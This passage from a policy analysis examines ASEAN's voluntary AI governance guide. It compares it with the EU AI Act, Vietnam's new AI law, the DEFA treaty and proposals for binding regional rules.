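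Other estimates differ widely. Boston Consulting Group's *Unlocking Southeast Asia's AI Potential* puts the gain at about US$120 billion by 2027 for the six largest ASEAN economies. Asian Development Bank modelling, reported by TechNode Global, gives productivity gains of 0.2% to 6.9% for developing Asia, depending on the speed of adoption. These figures cover different countries, years and kinds of AI, so they don't refute Kearney's, but even the top of the bank's range is well below 10%.

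All of these numbers are about what AI might be worth, and they don't show which rules would secure that value. Kao writes that the gains "will not materialise automatically" and calls for infrastructure, training and governance, but he doesn't claim that voluntary rules would produce the gains. Quach and Huang likewise argue that the outcome will depend on each economy's ability to absorb the technology and its position in the AI supply chain. EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, reports that one in five of the 330 executives surveyed in six ASEAN markets named talent as the biggest challenge in scaling AI.

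The Kearney study itself may contain the best evidence that other things matter more than AI law. EDBI reported that AI investment between 2015 and 2019 came to US$155 per person in the United States, US$21 in China and US$2 in Southeast Asia. In Singapore it was US$68. No ASEAN state had a comprehensive AI law in those years, so differences in such laws cannot explain why Singapore was so far ahead of its neighbours.

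### A Malaysian company that sells in the EU

Interoperability means that a company can meet several countries' AI rules with largely the same work, even though the rules differ. For example, a Malaysian company might sell software that checks retinal photographs for signs of diabetic eye disease to clinics in Malaysia and Thailand, and want to sell it in Germany too.

To sell in Germany, the company has to comply with EU law whatever ASEAN decides. The EU's medical device law already applies. According to *Exploring Opportunities and Challenges of AI in Primary Healthcare*, most AI medical devices need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products against EU rules. The AI Act's high-risk duties also apply to medical devices from August 2028. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* reports that a political agreement in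 May 2026 settled that both laws apply. However, in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), Germany's association of TÜV testing companies warned that a pending reform of device law could take medical devices out of the AI Act. Even then, the company would need approval under device law.

If it has followed the Guide at home, the company already has some of what it needs:

| Work | Under the Guide | For sale in the EU | Can the company reuse it? |
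|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Advised; the company chooses the rating | Required; the law sets the category | Mostly |
| Training data | Should be diverse and representative | Must meet legal quality requirements | Yes, if the data also represent European patients |
| Records | Audit trail advised | Technical documentation required | Partly, after reworking |
| Outside check | None required | Assessment by a notified body | No |

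The saving is in engineering time and paperwork, and it could be large for a small company. It would grow if both regions used the same technical standards. The Guide already refers developers to international ISO standards on data. In *An AI opportunity agenda for ASEAN*, Google asks member states to adopt common standards to reduce the burden on smaller businesses, which would serve its own interests as well as those of small exporters.

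A voluntary guide can't change the last row of the table. When the company rates its own software and checks its own tests, European regulators have no certificate to accept. Article 39 of the AI Act allows inspection bodies outside the EU to do the work of notified bodies, but only if the EU has an agreement with their country. A binding Malaysian AI law would not be enough by itself, because Malaysia would also need qualified inspectors and an agreement with the EU. The EU is short of inspectors too. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates* describes slow progress in appointing notified bodies under the Act, so even a well-prepared company may have to wait.

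The Secretariat presents the Guide as a way to make AI rules interoperable across borders, but also praises it for leaving the details to companies and local regulators. These aims are in tension, because the more details each regulator decides for itself, the less compliance work a company can reuse in other countries. If Malaysia and Thailand asked for different tests of the same retinal software, the company would have to duplicate work before it got to Germany.

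Some exporters will follow the EU's rules everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper to maintain than two. Researchers call this the "Brussels effect", and *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) suggests it could make the AI Act a de facto global standard. Ronald Chan, a consultant writing in The Star, calls EU compliance the emerging "global baseline" and says ASEAN companies can turn it into a selling point. That is plausible for medical software and car parts. A company that sells only in Malaysia has no such reason to follow the AI Act, and its customers still rely for protection on Malaysian law and whatever parts of the Guide the company chooses to adopt.

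## Diversity among member states and the question of binding rules

Another argument for voluntary rules, which comes mainly from outside commentators, is that ASEAN's members differ too much to share a binding rulebook. It has three steps:

1. The members differ in wealth, digital readiness, political system and laws on speech.
2. A single binding rulebook would suit some of them badly, and others could not enforce it.
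3. The instrument they share should therefore be voluntary.

ASEAN's member states differ widely. In CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix*, Singapore ranks second in the world for government AI readiness, Laos 137th and Myanmar 143rd. Only about 34% of people in Timor-Leste used the internet in 2023, and in early 2026 Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste still had no working data protection law, according to Fulcrum. The members also include liberal democracies and one-party communist states, and these governments censor different things.

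Kan Min Yen, the Singapore computer scientist, supported the second step when he told DW that strict regulation "may be overly taxing to implement and oversee" for ASEAN governments and companies. *Charting ASEAN's Path to AI Governance* (Trajano, 2025) likewise argues that a voluntary framework lets each country match its rules to its readiness. But Trajano, a research fellow at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, also argues that binding regulation is "the next logical step" once states have a baseline of technical and regulatory capacity.

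In July 2026, Kao asked for AI governance that is mindful of "diverse needs and stages of development". He was talking about who should shape global rules, and he didn't offer diversity as a reason to keep ASEAN's own rules voluntary.

Money and training can improve a country's readiness, but they won't change its political system, which matters most for rules about content. After AI-generated deepfakes circulated during its midterm elections, the Philippines required transparency about the use of AI in elections. An ASEAN-wide rule against false political content would mean something quite different in Vietnam or Laos, where one party rules. Political differences matter much less for a rule that companies must test diagnostic software for errors. Diversity among member states is therefore a strong argument against a common law on deepfakes but a fairly weak one against a common standard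 for medical AI.

### Cannot, would not, should not

People who cite ASEAN's diversity often run together three claims:

- **ASEAN cannot legislate.** This is true, but its members can still bind one another by treaty.
- **The members would not agree to binding AI rules.** This is a prediction about eleven governments, and it could be right this year and wrong in five years.
- **Binding rules would be unwise even if everyone agreed to them.** Only this claim defends the Guide on its merits.

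If Laos can't train enough inspectors by 2028, that would justify giving it more time or paying for the training, but not leaving companies in Singapore without legal duties.

### Vietnam's AI law

Vietnam passed Southeast Asia's first AI law in December 2025, three months after Trajano wrote that no member state had one. It takes effect in phases over four years from March 2026. The law sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk. Providers classify their own systems, and high-risk systems need a conformity assessment before use.

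Vietnam borrowed the idea of risk levels from the EU but changed it. According to Fulcrum, Vietnam's levels cover only lawful AI, whereas the EU counts banned systems as its top level. Vietnam also classifies systems by their impact, while the EU classifies them by their use. The Vietnamese drafters also drew on the more innovation-led approaches of South Korea and Japan. The government left many enforcement details for later and planned to appoint the regulators during 2026, so the text alone doesn't show how burdensome the law will be.

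The table shows how far national positions had diverged by February 2026. It is based on Fulcrum, except for the Philippines entry, which is based on Trajano's account from September 2025.

| Member state | Position | Who decides what is high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Binding AI law, in phases from March 2026 | The provider, under levels set by law |
| Thailand | Draft law with no clear date | Regulators for each sector |
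| Indonesia | Presidential regulations in preparation | Regulators for each sector |
| Brunei, Malaysia, Singapore | Voluntary frameworks | Mostly the company |
| Philippines | Rules for particular areas, such as elections and personal data | No general category |
| Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar | National AI strategies still in development | No general category |
| Timor-Leste | Digital strategy that does not mention AI | No general category |

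If a bank used the same loan-scoring software in Vietnam, Thailand and Singapore, the software's risk classification could easily differ between the three countries. In Vietnam, the provider would classify it under the law. In Thailand, if the draft passes, the financial regulator would decide whether it counts as high-risk. In Singapore, the bank would largely judge for itself.

The Guide permits this fragmentation because it does not replace any national law. It has probably made the frameworks' principles more alike. Brunei cited it as a key influence on its own guide, and Trajano reports that Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos follow it closely. But agreeing that AI should be fair and transparent doesn't settle who must test a system or what happens if nobody does.

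A binding ASEAN text might have prevented some of the divergence if it had come before Vietnam's law. Now the members would have to write a treaty that accommodates Vietnam's risk levels or persuade Vietnam to amend them. Each new national law makes a regional one harder to negotiate, though it also gives the negotiators a working example.

Thailand's experience supports the diversity argument better than Vietnam's does. Thai officials began in 2023 with a draft that used the EU AI Act as a template, and the work then stalled for two years. The agency in charge later explained the draft needed refining to suit local circumstances. If the EU's text was a poor fit for Thailand, which has one of the region's more established AI sectors, it would probably fit Laos worse. This is a good argument against copying the AI Act, but Thailand redrafted its law rather than abandoning it.

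### What DEFA requires on AI

ASEAN ministers signed DEFA, the digital trade treaty, in Manila on 14 November 2026 after three years of negotiation. The Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., handed it to Kao the next day, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026). Cepeda (2026) reports in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* that the treaty enters into force 180 days after signing, which would be 13 May 2027. Governments also have to complete their domestic approvals, which in the Philippines means ratification, an official told BusinessWorld.

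ASEAN's members signed a binding treaty on digital policy despite their differences, but its AI provisions appear to require very little of them. In ASEAN's *Framework for Negotiating DEFA* (2023), the aim for AI and other emerging topics was to "establish mechanisms for regulatory cooperation". The negotiators had largely finished the AI provisions by October 2025, well before those on data flows and payments. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *What ASEAN's New Digital Architecture Means for Canada*, the chapters finished early generally covered less sensitive areas of regulation, where members could settle for broad principles and cooperation.

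Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO, was blunter in November 2025. Its *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement Substantially Concluded* (2026) describes the provisions on emerging technologies as cooperation and the sharing of best practice that "lack binding obligations". Both analyses predate the signing, but the final wording seems unlikely to be stronger, because the negotiators spent their last months on other chapters.

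DEFA's duty to cooperate applies to governments, not AI developers. After the treaty enters into force, a company in Bangkok will still have to test its software only if Thai law or a customer requires it. One part of the treaty may even protect developers from governments. *ASEAN Set To Sign Digital Economy Agreement In November* (Anas Abu Hassan, 2026) reports that Singapore's trade ministry lists source code among the subjects the treaty covers. JETRO expected this provision to shield companies from forced disclosure of their code, with exceptions for national security.

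Isono (磯野, 2026), of Japan's Institute of Developing Economies, objects in *ASEANデジタル経済枠組み協定（DEFA）の意義* to judging the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) by the number of its binding commitments. Isono argues that ASEAN integrates through implementation, meaning joint projects, training and gradual harmonisation of rules. This is a reasonable defence of DEFA as a trade agreement, since a payment system that works across borders is useful whatever the treaty says about it. The argument is weaker for AI safety, because the companies that most need to change their behaviour may be the least willing to join such projects.

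DEFA is more damaging to the third step of the diversity argument, because ASEAN's officials cited the members' differences as a reason to have the treaty. In their statement on the end of negotiations (ASEAN, 2026), they expected the treaty to "help narrow development gaps" and to support economies at different stages of digital development. It does this partly through "ASEAN Minus X", in which the members that are ready go first and the others join later. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, told reporters that this flexibility lets ASEAN avoid moving at the pace of its slowest member.

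The same method might work less well for AI duties. Countries that link their payment systems early benefit straight away, which gives the rest a reason to join. With testing requirements, early adopters take on the cost first, and a member that stays out might attract companies that want to avoid the tests. A binding AI agreement would need some benefit that only participants receive, such as acceptance of each other's test results.

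### What the Philippine chairmanship produced

In January 2024 Martin Romualdez, then speaker of the Philippine House of Representatives, said at the World Economic Forum that Manila wanted ASEAN to adopt a legal framework for AI similar to the Philippines' draft legislation. He said the Philippines could pursue this as ASEAN chair in 2026.

The chairmanship has now ended, and no such framework has emerged. At the May summit in Cebu, the leaders mainly treated AI as something for small businesses to use. In their statement, ASEAN (2026), they described it as "a transformative tool" for small firms and health services, and looked forward to a declaration on AI-powered growth for small firms. They also welcomed a Philippine proposal for an "AI MSME Hub", according to GMA News' *PH pushes AI hub proposal to support MSMEs* (2026). (MSMEs are micro, small and medium-sized enterprises.)

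The headline of *ASEAN rewrites charter for first time in nearly 20 years* (Esguerra, 2026) credits the Cebu summit with adopting "AI accords", but the article mentions only that leaders recognised AI's role in forecasting energy needs, monitoring food systems and delivering social protection. The leaders also amended the ASEAN Charter in Cebu, for the first time since 2007, but officials explained this as a step to bring in Timor-Leste.

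Kao said in July that ASEAN aimed to adopt the small-business declaration at the November summit in Manila. Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026) does not mention the declaration, though a short news report could easily leave it out. Whether or not the leaders adopted it, the declaration concerns skills and the use of AI, which is very different from what Romualdez had in mind.

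Two other AI initiatives, neither of them a law for companies, came out of the Manila meetings on 17 November. India and ASEAN committed to the responsible and ethical use of AI in disaster management, including early warning, according to IANS's *India, ASEAN commit to ethical use of AI in disaster management* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, announced a partnership with ASEAN on AI safety and security, as Sputnik Việt Nam reported in *ASEAN* (2026).

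There is no sign that the Philippines ever presented a legal text to the other members. Romualdez was a legislator and did not run the country's foreign policy, and by 2026 he was no longer speaker. The episode shows that the host government had other priorities for AI, but not how the other ten members would have responded to a proposal for binding rules.

### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

Of ASEAN's plans, ASEAN AI SAFE comes closest to a regional AI institution. The digital ministers endorsed the project in January 2025, and Malaysia led a feasibility study, according to Weekly Echo's *Malaysia champions ASEAN AI Safety Network for safer, innovative regional AI ecosystem*. In August 2025, Kao looked forward to its formal establishment "by early 2026" (Malay Mail, 2025). On 26 October 2025, the leaders adopted the declaration to create it (opening lines in ASEAN, 2025).

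The network did not launch in early 2026. In July, Kao told an audience in Shanghai that it "will be formally established within this year", but by 5 December no announcement of its opening had turned up. A delay of some months is ordinary for a body that eleven governments have to set up together, so it is weak evidence of whether they support it.

The plans give the ASEAN AI Safety Network little power. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) lists its purposes as promoting best practice, research, training, and collaboration with industry and foreign partners. It will support the meetings of ASEAN's senior digital officials, and The Star reported in October 2025 that it would have its headquarters in Kuala Lumpur. These descriptions include no power to inspect a model, demand a company's test results or impose a fine. In his July speech,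 Kao did not mention a budget or staff, or explain which governments would pay.

Even without legal powers, the network could, for example, run shared tests of AI models in Thai or Khmer, which smaller members could not easily afford alone. That would take money and technical staff, so funding will probably matter more in the network's first years than its lack of enforcement powers.

### Proposals for monitored or binding rules

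The mildest proposal is for ASEAN to check whether anyone uses the Guide. The Lowy Institute calls for a regional review mechanism to make implementation consistent across the member states. ASEAN's members already accept some monitoring of their economic commitments. In Cebu, the leaders welcomed an enhanced framework for tracking progress on ASEAN's economic plan and called for a mid-term review and "transparent progress reporting". A similar review of the Guide would intrude no further on members' sovereignty, which is the usual objection because they avoid interfering in one another's affairs. The review could cover what governments have done, but it would reveal little about companies, which don't have to report whether they follow the Guide.

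The Lowy Institute also wants every member to set up a national AI office, with technical support and funding for those that need it. Malaysia has had one since 2024. Fulcrum describes a cheaper option, in which existing data protection authorities would also supervise AI. According to Fulcrum, Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand are better placed to do this. It would not work yet in Cambodia, Myanmar or Timor-Leste, which lack the necessary data protection law. Those countries would have to build a national AI office almost from nothing, and the Lowy proposal doesn't identify who would fund it.

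Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* goes furthest, proposing a binding ASEAN agreement that borrows risk levels, sanctions, technical assistance and phased deadlines from the EU AI Act. Its author, Kyle Dane Ballogan, is a political science graduate in the Philippines. Phased deadlines are a sensible way to handle differences in capacity, because Singapore could start years before Laos. The agreement therefore need not take the uniform approach that CSIS thinks differences in readiness may make "impractical, if not impossible".

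Phasing does not address sovereignty, as Ballogan's own precedent shows. He cites ASEAN's 2002 treaty on haze, the smoke that drifts across borders from forest and peat fires, as proof that the members can bind themselves. But Indonesia, the source of much of the smoke, did not ratify it until 2014. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if a member that hosted many developers or data centres stayed out.

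A protocol to DEFA might be easier than a separate treaty. ERIA's *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future* recommended putting AI commitments into DEFA during the talks. The negotiators settled for cooperation, but the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada notes that members can develop the agreement through later protocols. A protocol limited to testing and incident reports for products such as medical software would avoid the dispute over political speech, but governments that have so far preferred guidance would still have to agree to it.

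Much would depend on Singapore, which has the region's strongest regulators and chairs ASEAN in 2027. Trajano argues that Singapore risks setting "a negative example" if it does not lead on binding rules, and Ballogan suggests that it could finish what the Philippines started. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said at the closing ceremony in Manila that he wanted further steps towards a single ASEAN market. Common AI rules would make that easier. But Singapore's own AI framework is voluntary, so the country would have to ask its neighbours to accept duties it has not yet placed on companies at home.
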